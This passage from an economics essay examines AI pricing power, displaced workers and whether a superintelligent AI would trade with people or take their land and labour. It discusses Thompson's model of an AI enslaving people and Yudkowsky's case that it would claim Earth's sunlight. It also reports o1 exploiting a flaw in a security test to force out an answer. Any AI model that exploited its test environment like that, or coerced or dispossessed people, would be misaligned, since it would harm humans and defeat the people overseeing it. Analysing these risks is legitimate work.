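where m is the cost of making a unit with workers, F is the licence fee and φ the access fee. The cost of the skilled labour that a firm still needs for each unit when it uses AI is s, and σ measures how readily buyers switch between varieties.

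Suppose that before AI, a unit takes $4 of skilled labour and $10 of unskilled labour. When all firms adopt AI, the unskilled workers crowd into services and their wage falls by 30%. A firm that went back to unskilled workers would now pay $4 + $7 = $11 a unit. If AI users still need the $4 of skilled labour, the monopolist can charge at most $7 a unit for usage. If it also charges an access fee as large as the licence fee, and σ is 5, that limit falls to about $5.25.

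The cost of hiring people back therefore limits the fee the monopolist can charge. When displaced workers can earn less elsewhere, they are cheaper to rehire, so the limit is lower. A programme that helped them find better-paid work could let the monopolist charge more, unless the government also capped the fees.

### How voluntary purchases can make a country poorer

In the simplest version of Athey and Scott Morton's model, where both sectors sell at fixed world prices, AI always raises national income, though less so when it costs more. In their main model, national income can fall because firms consider only their own costs. It makes no difference to a firm whether it pays a fee at home or abroad, but the country loses the money that goes abroad.

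This example applies their formulas to a simple case. There is one kind of worker, who can earn the same wage in services as before. Households spend half their income on each sector, σ is 5, and running the AI costs a tenth as much as employing a worker. The foreign company takes its payment in services.

| Sellers and regulation | Usage fee (wage = 1) | Access fee (licence fee = 1) | Number of firms (before AI = 100) | National real income, compared with before AI |
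|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing sellers | 0.10 | None | 100 | × 3.16 |
| Monopolist, no regulation | 0.71 | 3 | 23 | × 0.91 |
| Monopolist, access fee banned | 1.00 | None | 100 | × 1.00 |
| Monopolist, usage fee capped at 0.50 | 0.50 | 15 | 6 | × 0.89 |
| Monopolist, usage fee capped at 0.50 and access fee banned | 0.50 | None | 100 | × 1.41 |

Without regulation, the monopolist makes the country 9% poorer, although every firm uses AI by choice and no worker's wage falls. Products are cheaper, but households have far fewer varieties, which cancels the benefit. Because the access fee drives out most firms, the country also loses most of its licence revenue, which used to make up a tenth of national income. If all firms gave up AI together, the country would recover its losses. But no firm gains by giving it up alone, just as no farmer in Graham's wheat-and-watches example gains by going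 back to watchmaking alone.

A cap on the usage fee alone makes the loss slightly worse here, because the monopolist responds with a much higher access fee. A ban on the access fee alone prevents the loss, but the whole benefit of AI still goes abroad. The country gains only when it limits both fees. Athey and Scott Morton conclude more generally that regulating only one fee may not help, because a monopolist that already charges the most that firms will accept can make up for a cap on one fee by raising the other.

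However, their main model doesn't explain how the country pays for its AI, since neither sector exports anything. Households' spending has to cover both domestic incomes and the fees that go abroad, but in the model it equals domestic incomes alone. The example avoids this problem by having the company take payment in services. Athey and Scott Morton call their models stylised. The models show how a monopoly could make a country poorer, but they don't estimate how likely that is or how large the loss would be for any actual country.

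### Double harm to displaced workers

In many trade models, workers who lose from a cheap import benefit when its price rises, because firms hire some of them back. Athey and Scott Morton describe a case, which they call "double harm", in which workers lose from the import and lose again when its price rises. In their main model, each firm either uses AI or doesn't, so until the fees reach the limit, raising them makes products more expensive without bringing back any jobs.

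Suppose an unskilled worker spends half of their income on services and half on products. AI arrives at a moderate price, their wage falls by 30%, and products become 45% cheaper. If the price of services doesn't change, the worker's real income falls by 6%. The monopolist then raises its fees until products are only 30% cheaper than before AI, which leaves the worker's real income 16% lower than before AI. It can't raise them much further, because hiring people back would also cost about 30% less. If competing sellers had made products 70% cheaper instead, the worker would have been 28% better off than before AI, even with the lower wage.

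Higher AI fees can leave unskilled workers better off. They shrink the sector that uses AI, so some skilled workers move into services. If unskilled workers there need skilled colleagues, as hospital porters need doctors, this move can raise unskilled wages by more than prices rise. But both groups lose if they can easily do each other's jobs.

Athey and Scott Morton also show how double harm could arise when both sectors sell at world prices and firms can choose how much AI to use. At a moderate AI price, firms use some AI and rely mostly on skilled workers, which hurts the unskilled. At a very low AI price, AI replaces most of the skilled workers too, and the sector depends relatively more on unskilled labour again. A higher AI price would then make that sector shrink and lower the unskilled wage further. They give a numerical example in which firms switch methods this way, but they don't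 calculate the wages.

Lehr and Restrepo (2025) used American data to ask what an AI company should charge if it cared about more than profit. A company that also valued people's welfare should charge less than the profit-maximising price, closer to its own costs. One that mainly wanted to avoid disrupting the labour market should charge more than the profit-maximising price in the short run, especially if its AI might displace low-income workers. A higher price can protect jobs if it delays adoption, but not once every firm has adopted AI, as in Athey and Scott Morton's main model.

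### How competitive is the supply of AI?

The price of a given level of AI capability has been falling quickly, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that sellers compete. Thompson and colleagues' estimates of algorithmic and hardware progress show that costs have fallen too, and even a monopolist may lower its price when its costs fall. Prices that stayed close to the cost of running the AI would be better evidence of competition. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a monopolist charges close to what it would cost to employ people instead.

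Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are stronger evidence. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind the best closed models. If the cost of doing a given job with the best model halves every year, a model four months behind would do it for about 26% more. The owner of the best model could therefore charge at most about 26% above its own running costs without losing customers to the open model.

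For jobs that only the newest models can do, there is no such limit until an open model catches up. The limit also depends on companies continuing to release open models, and they may struggle to earn back their training costs. Athey and Scott Morton argue that open models and fast followers can keep prices down, and they cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that it may be hard to stop others from copying an innovation. But they warn that restricting profits too much could weaken the incentive to develop better AI.

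Open models don't solve concentration in chips, because they need chips too. Athey and Scott Morton name Nvidia's dominance in advanced chips as a possible bottleneck. If one company controls the supply of chips, competition between AI developers may raise that company's profits more than it lowers prices for users.

Who pays for expensive chips depends on what people sell. In the care-and-goods economy, the price of care rises with the rent for machine-hours, so the chip maker gains mainly at the expense of other companies in the AI sector. But people whose work doesn't compete with AI would pay more for AI-made products and couldn't charge more for their own work.

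Athey and Scott Morton see similar risks in data and distribution. A company that controls a mobile operating system or widely used office software could favour its own AI, and even a rival with better AI might then fail to reach customers. Competition authorities in Britain and the United States have published reports on such risks and are monitoring commercial relationships between AI companies. Small countries may also have fewer sellers to choose from than there are in the world market, because some AI companies may not think it worthwhile to adapt their products for a small market.

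A country can improve its bargaining position if it controls something AI companies need, such as data or access to its financial system. But Athey and Scott Morton warn that a country that stops making things for itself may lose skills and supply chains that are expensive to rebuild, leaving it with less power to bargain over the price of AI.

Suppose that in the care-and-goods economy, after years of providing only care, people can make just half a unit of goods in an hour instead of a whole one. A single buyer could then offer them just over half a unit of goods for a unit of care, and they would accept. Their real income would be about 71% of what it would have been if they had never traded.

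## Ants, horses and partners who cannot walk away

Even if AI buyers compete for people's work, arranging that work could take more machine time than it saves. In the care-and-goods economy, an hour of human care saves the AI sector 6 minutes of machine time. But the AI sector may have to spend machine time finding the person, explaining the job and checking the result. Because it only breaks even on trade with people, it has to deduct the value of that time from what it pays them.

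People won't accept less than 1 unit of goods for an hour of care, because they could make that much themselves. The AI sector needs 0.6 minutes to make that unit, so it can spend at most 5.4 of the 6 minutes on dealing with the person. If dealing takes longer, no price suits both sides and the trade ends.

Now suppose AI becomes ten times as productive in both care and goods. An hour of human care then saves only 36 seconds of machine time, and the limit on time spent dealing with the human drops to about 32 seconds.

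| Machine time spent dealing, per hour of care | Price people receive | Human real income, compared with autarky | Price after tenfold AI progress | Human real income after tenfold AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | × 3.16 | 10 | × 3.16 |
| 15 seconds | 9.6 | × 3.10 | 5.8 | × 2.42 |
| 30 seconds | 9.2 | × 3.03 | 1.7 | × 1.29 |
| 3 minutes | 5 | × 2.24 | No trade | × 1.00 |
| 6 minutes | No trade | × 1.00 | No trade | × 1.00 |

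AI progress that is equal in both products doesn't affect the human wage if trading takes no resources, but it can end the trade if trading takes a fixed amount of machine time.

How much this matters depends on whether AI also gets faster at dealing with people. If AI that works ten times as fast also writes instructions and checks results ten times as fast, trade continues as before. The time spent waiting for people is harder to reduce. An AI system can do other work while someone reads its message, but a robot holding a beam for a human welder can't do anything else until the welder finishes.

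People could also arrange the trades themselves. An hour of care sells for 10 units of goods, so a person could spend up to nine more hours finding the buyer and agreeing on the details before they would end up with more by making goods. Equal AI progress in both products doesn't change that limit.

If trade ends, people go back to making their own goods, and their real income falls by about two-thirds, to the autarky level. It falls no further as long as they keep the land, tools and skills needed to live without AI.

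### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a very powerful AI would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. *We Don't Trade With Ants* (Katja Grace, 2023) argues that this has little to do with power. Ants could do plenty of useful work for us, such as clearing buildup from pipes or chasing other insects off crops. We can't get this work by force, because killing the ants would yield only some dirt and a few crumbs.

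Grace estimates what an ant colony might charge to clean a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. From the speed at which meat ants strip a carcass, she guesses that a colony could move 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs on the floor. Human cleaners cost about $35 an hour, so $5 would pay for less than nine minutes of sweeping. The ants are cheaper only if sweeping the floor takes longer than that, but she chose this as one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage.

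In her view, we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return. They may also lack the memory to keep a promise. Even a simple agreement would help both sides. For example, the ants could leave a house in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden. AI systems can talk to people, so this barrier wouldn't stop them from trading with us.

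Grace's argument shows that a large difference in power doesn't by itself make trade pointless. It gives less reason to think that people would have much to offer AI. Ants can do things that people can't, but Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. Communication, which we lack with ants, also makes coercion easier, because an AI system that can offer people a job can also threaten them.

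### When involving a person costs more than the work

Even when people are better at part of a job, it may be cheaper not to involve them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a series of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or have AI attempt it, check the result and repeat until the AI succeeds. AI can also do several steps in a row, called a chain, and the worker then checks only the final result.

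They give an example with three steps. The times in the table could be minutes.

| Step | Time to do it by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected checking time if AI does the step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the worker picks the quicker method for each step separately, the first two are done by hand and the third with AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. But if AI does all three, the worker skips the slow check after the first step and needs only 4 minutes to check each attempt. The whole chain succeeds about 26% of the time, so the worker expects to spend 15.6 minutes checking 3.9 attempts. The worker therefore uses AI for the second step, even though it usually fails at that step and a person could do it in half the time.

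Demirer and colleagues say this overturns comparative advantage. By their definition, people have the comparative advantage at a step if doing it by hand takes less of the worker's time than having AI do it alone. That definition leaves out how the step affects the rest of the job. Once those effects are included, the firm still chooses the cheapest arrangement, as it would in Ricardo's theory. But the result does show that people can be better at a step and still lose the work.

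The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, AI is fairly good at two of four steps. If these two are next to each other, the firm has AI do both. If a step that AI is bad at comes between them, the firm uses no AI. Human work may therefore last longer in jobs where the steps AI does well are scattered.

Their data fit this pattern. AI tends to do runs of neighbouring steps, and it is more likely to do a given kind of step in jobs where it also does the steps on either side. A language model generated the step order in one of their two datasets, but the runs also appear in the other, where practitioners documented the order. The comparison between jobs can't rule out that some jobs suit AI better for reasons the researchers didn't measure.

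The model assumes that AI attempts cost nothing beyond the worker's time, and its result about the second step assumes that the rest of the job stays the same. That result also concerns people checking AI. If AI did most of the work in an economy, machines might more often have to check people, but interrupting an automated process to involve someone would still have a cost. In the model, making AI more reliable never returns a step to a person.

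### Why the horse lost its job

When Tabarrok argued that AGI wouldn't make human labour worthless, many readers asked about horses. Horses must have had a comparative advantage over engines in something, but their numbers fell anyway. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, a 2025 blog post, cites figures showing 40% fewer horses worldwide than in 1890, and 90% fewer in Europe.

Suppose a horse eats $10 of feed a day and does work worth $15. Then an engine becomes available that does the same work for $6. The horse's work still has value, but only $6, so its owner loses $4 a day by keeping it. The owner stops breeding horses and may send this one to slaughter.

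If the horse had owned a pasture and could have refused to leave, it could have stopped working and kept grazing. People who own land and can refuse to work are in a much stronger position than the horse was, but people without land may be unable to live on what they earn, as Noah Smith's critics pointed out.

### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the example of horses to argue that comparative advantage would not protect people from superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at practically everything. He is responding to a claim, common among people who want faster AI development, that such an AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large.

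Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that fraction of its energy to leave a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares asking the AI to do this with asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Being able to easily afford $77 does not give Arnault a reason to hand it over.

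Yudkowsky compares people buying Earth's sunlight from the AI to selling Arnault a cookie for $77. Arnault would pay that only if he valued the cookie at more than $77 and couldn't get one for less elsewhere. Likewise, people would have to use the sunlight to make something that the AI valued more than whatever it could make with the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

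Yudkowsky illustrates the usual argument for trade with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that make hot dogs and buns. Trading cuts the work Freedonia needs to get what it wants from 26 hours to 25, and Sylvania's from 50 to 45. But if Freedonia could save 3 hours by taking Sylvania's land, it would gain three times as much as it does from trading. He objects that the gains from comparative advantage are calculated on the assumption that everyone's labour "just ontologically goes on existing", whatever the stronger side does.

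The argument also assumes that some superintelligence would want all the sunlight rather than a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky expects this because companies profit from persistent AI and would replace one that did only a little. He cites a security test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the test system, used it to start the program, and made it output the answer. This is good evidence that training on hard problems can produce persistence, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy.

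Yudkowsky's argument does not prove that a superintelligence would destroy humanity. An AI that valued people could keep them alive using very few resources. He notes that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly one two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He claims that our survival would then depend on the AI's values rather than on the size of the solar system or what people had to sell.

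### The right to be left alone

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* agrees with most of this but objects that Yudkowsky makes it sound as if Ricardo's theory had failed. The theory says that trade makes both sides better off than they would be without it, so it applies only if each side owns itself and can choose not to trade. Horses never traded with their owners and couldn't opt out, so their fate is not evidence against the theory.

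In the post's hypothetical, a dictator of England has conquered Portugal. The dictator would still want each country to do the work at which it has the comparative advantage. In Ricardo's example, having England make the cloth and Portugal the wine saves the labour of 30 men for a year. But the dictator wouldn't have to send Portugal any cloth in return, so specialising this way would not guarantee that the Portuguese benefit.

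The post makes a similar point about the European conquest of America. As Ricardo's theory implies, Europeans could gain more by trading with Native Americans than by leaving them alone, but they could gain even more by taking the land. The two sides traded extensively, in furs and deerskins for example, but this didn't stop Europeans from taking most of the land. The post adds that a conqueror sometimes takes both the land and the labour.

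### What the larger partner would lose

As the AI sector grows, it has less to lose if trade with people ends. In the many-goods example, the sector would lose 41% of its real income if it had one machine-hour, but only 0.01% if it had 1,000.

An AI sector with one machine-hour has a strong reason to protect the trade, so it would want people to be healthy, safe and free to sell their work. But one with 1,000 machine-hours gains only about a tenth of a machine-hour from the trade. Because competition gives people almost all the gains, the larger sector has almost no reason to protect the trade.

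An AI sector could gain much more by taking from people than by trading with them. In the care-and-goods economy, people's 100 hours of care are worth 10 machine-hours, so an AI sector that could force people to work would gain up to that amount, minus the resources needed to keep them alive. If it could also use their land and energy to run another 20 machine-hours, its gain from those resources alone would be 200 times its gain from trade in the many-goods example.

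These are still small amounts for an AI sector with 1,000 machine-hours, so even fairly minor difficulty in taking them could deter it. People could add to that difficulty by resisting, or other AI systems might defend them. In a market, owning land protects people because they can rent it out. But if property rights were not secure and people owned a large part of the world's land and energy, the AI sector would have much more to gain by taking it.

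People would give the AI sector only a slightly larger stake by selling their care more cheaply. At a price of 5 units of goods instead of 10, people's real income would fall by almost 30%, and the AI sector would still gain only 0.25% of its income. People would do better to secure legal protection while the AI sector still depends on them.

### Would a predator hold back?

The economist Henry Thompson (not the Thompson who commented on Restrepo's paper) is more optimistic. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), he considers a superintelligence that cares nothing for people but wants something they have, such as zinc to make paperclips, and asks when it would refrain from taking everything.

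If people can punish theft, and lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI will pay the market price. Thompson then assumes people lack this protection and looks for others.

| Situation | What restrains the AI | Condition | What people get |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft | Sanctions | Punishing costs people less than the theft | The market price |
| Several AIs are too strong to punish | People can move to a rival that takes less | The AI is patient enough | They lose part of their output |
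| One AI dominates and people can't leave | If it takes everything, people will produce less later | The AI is patient enough | They lose part of their output |
| The AI has only one chance to take | People haven't produced the zinc yet | The AI is patient enough to pay in advance | The market price, or bare subsistence if the AI ignores them |

In the second and third situations, the AI compares a large amount now with a steady income. If S is what it gets by taking everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T what it gets each year by taking only part, it holds back when

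δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s),

where δ is the value it places on a tonne of zinc next year compared with a tonne now. Suppose the AI can seize 100 tonnes this year and 20 in each later year, or take 60 every year. It takes the 60 if δ is at least 0.5.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But its patience also depends on what it could do with the zinc in the meantime. If it could double its resources every year by investing them, a tonne now would be worth two next year, and the AI's δ would be at most 0.5, however long it expected to live.

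The formula also assumes that people are needed to produce the zinc. Suppose that after seizing the mine, the AI could run it with machines and net 80 tonnes a year. Seizing it would then yield 100 tonnes this year and 80 every later year, which beats 60 a year however patient the AI is. Thompson suggests that the AI would still leave the mining to people because its computing power would have better uses. This argument from comparative advantage has the weakness Yudkowsky identified, since the mine itself may be worth more to the AI than the people who work it.

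Horse owners had a long-term interest in their animals' work, so they fed, sheltered and trained them until engines became cheaper. Thompson similarly says that a patient AI would feed and educate the people it enslaved, and keep them healthy, if this raised their output. His model gives the AI no reason to continue once machines can produce more with the same resources.

In both situations, the AI takes part of people's output and gives nothing back. People are worse off than if it had left them alone, so the autarky guarantee no longer holds.

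The last situation is more favourable to people. Thompson adapts it from Peter Leeson's study of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, so there is nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay first and wait for delivery. It does so if

β ≥ I / E,

where β is the value it places on a payoff at delivery compared with one now, I is its payoff from ignoring people and E its payoff from trade. (By the payoffs Thompson assigns, people do better here than when a dominant AI taxes them, although he describes each situation as worse for people than the one before.)

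If trading with people is worth hardly more to the AI than ignoring them, I / E is close to 1 and the AI must be almost perfectly patient. In the care-and-goods economy, a unit of care saves the AI sector 10 units of goods. If the sector values next year's goods at 80% of this year's, it will pay at most 8 units for care a year in advance. The delay is then another cost of dealing that people bear. People also need land to live on while they produce only for themselves, and an AI that wanted that land wouldn't ignore them.

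Thompson concludes that complete confiscation happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it is impatient. His model supports this for things that only people can produce, but the AI's patience doesn't protect people when it could take their resources and produce the same things itself.

He also considers an AI that wants nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People could pay it to stop, and he argues that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But they might still be unable to. To keep Earth's sunlight, they would have to offer the AI something it valued as much as the sunlight.

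### The argument over Seb Krier's website

In 2025, Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, published a website that let visitors divide work between people and AI systems. It showed that people would still have useful work to do even if AI were much better at everything. Simon Lermen responded that comparative advantage was a bad reason for hope. He argued that a more powerful side can often do better by taking than by trading, and that people's work might not pay for the food and space they need. He also objected that the website compared fixed numbers of people and AI systems, when companies can keep adding AI systems.

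One of Krier's defenders replied that Krier had explicitly written about AGI, not superintelligence. Lermen answered that the website had a section on superintelligence, and that even its AGI section gave AI a 1,000-fold lead in research. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* argued that Krier had acknowledged that comparative advantage wasn't enough to ensure that people would flourish, and that Lermen was attacking a position nobody held. Lermen said he had seen other people claim that comparative advantage meant everything would be fine.

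The distinction between AGI and superintelligence matters if it marks a difference in power. As long as AI systems are property and courts can enforce contracts, people can refuse a bad offer, and a theory of how to divide the work is useful. We can't use that theory to predict what would happen if AI systems became able to ignore the courts.

*On Comparative Advantage & AGI* makes a narrower criticism, that people's work may not pay enough to live on, and notes that about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished today. The same criticism came up in the debate over Noah Smith's argument. The post also claims that sufficiently cheap and capable AI would push wages towards zero. That requires further assumptions, such as competition with machines for land, because equal AI progress in both products leaves the wage unchanged in the care-and-goods economy. For people whose wages are too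 low, the post suggests a basic income or a share of AI profits.

It also suggests that these disputes are almost always about what AI will be able to do, and rarely about economics. This is true of much of the argument about wages, but less true of the argument about horses and sunlight, because an equally capable AI could leave people well off or destitute, depending on whether they could still refuse its offers and keep what they own.
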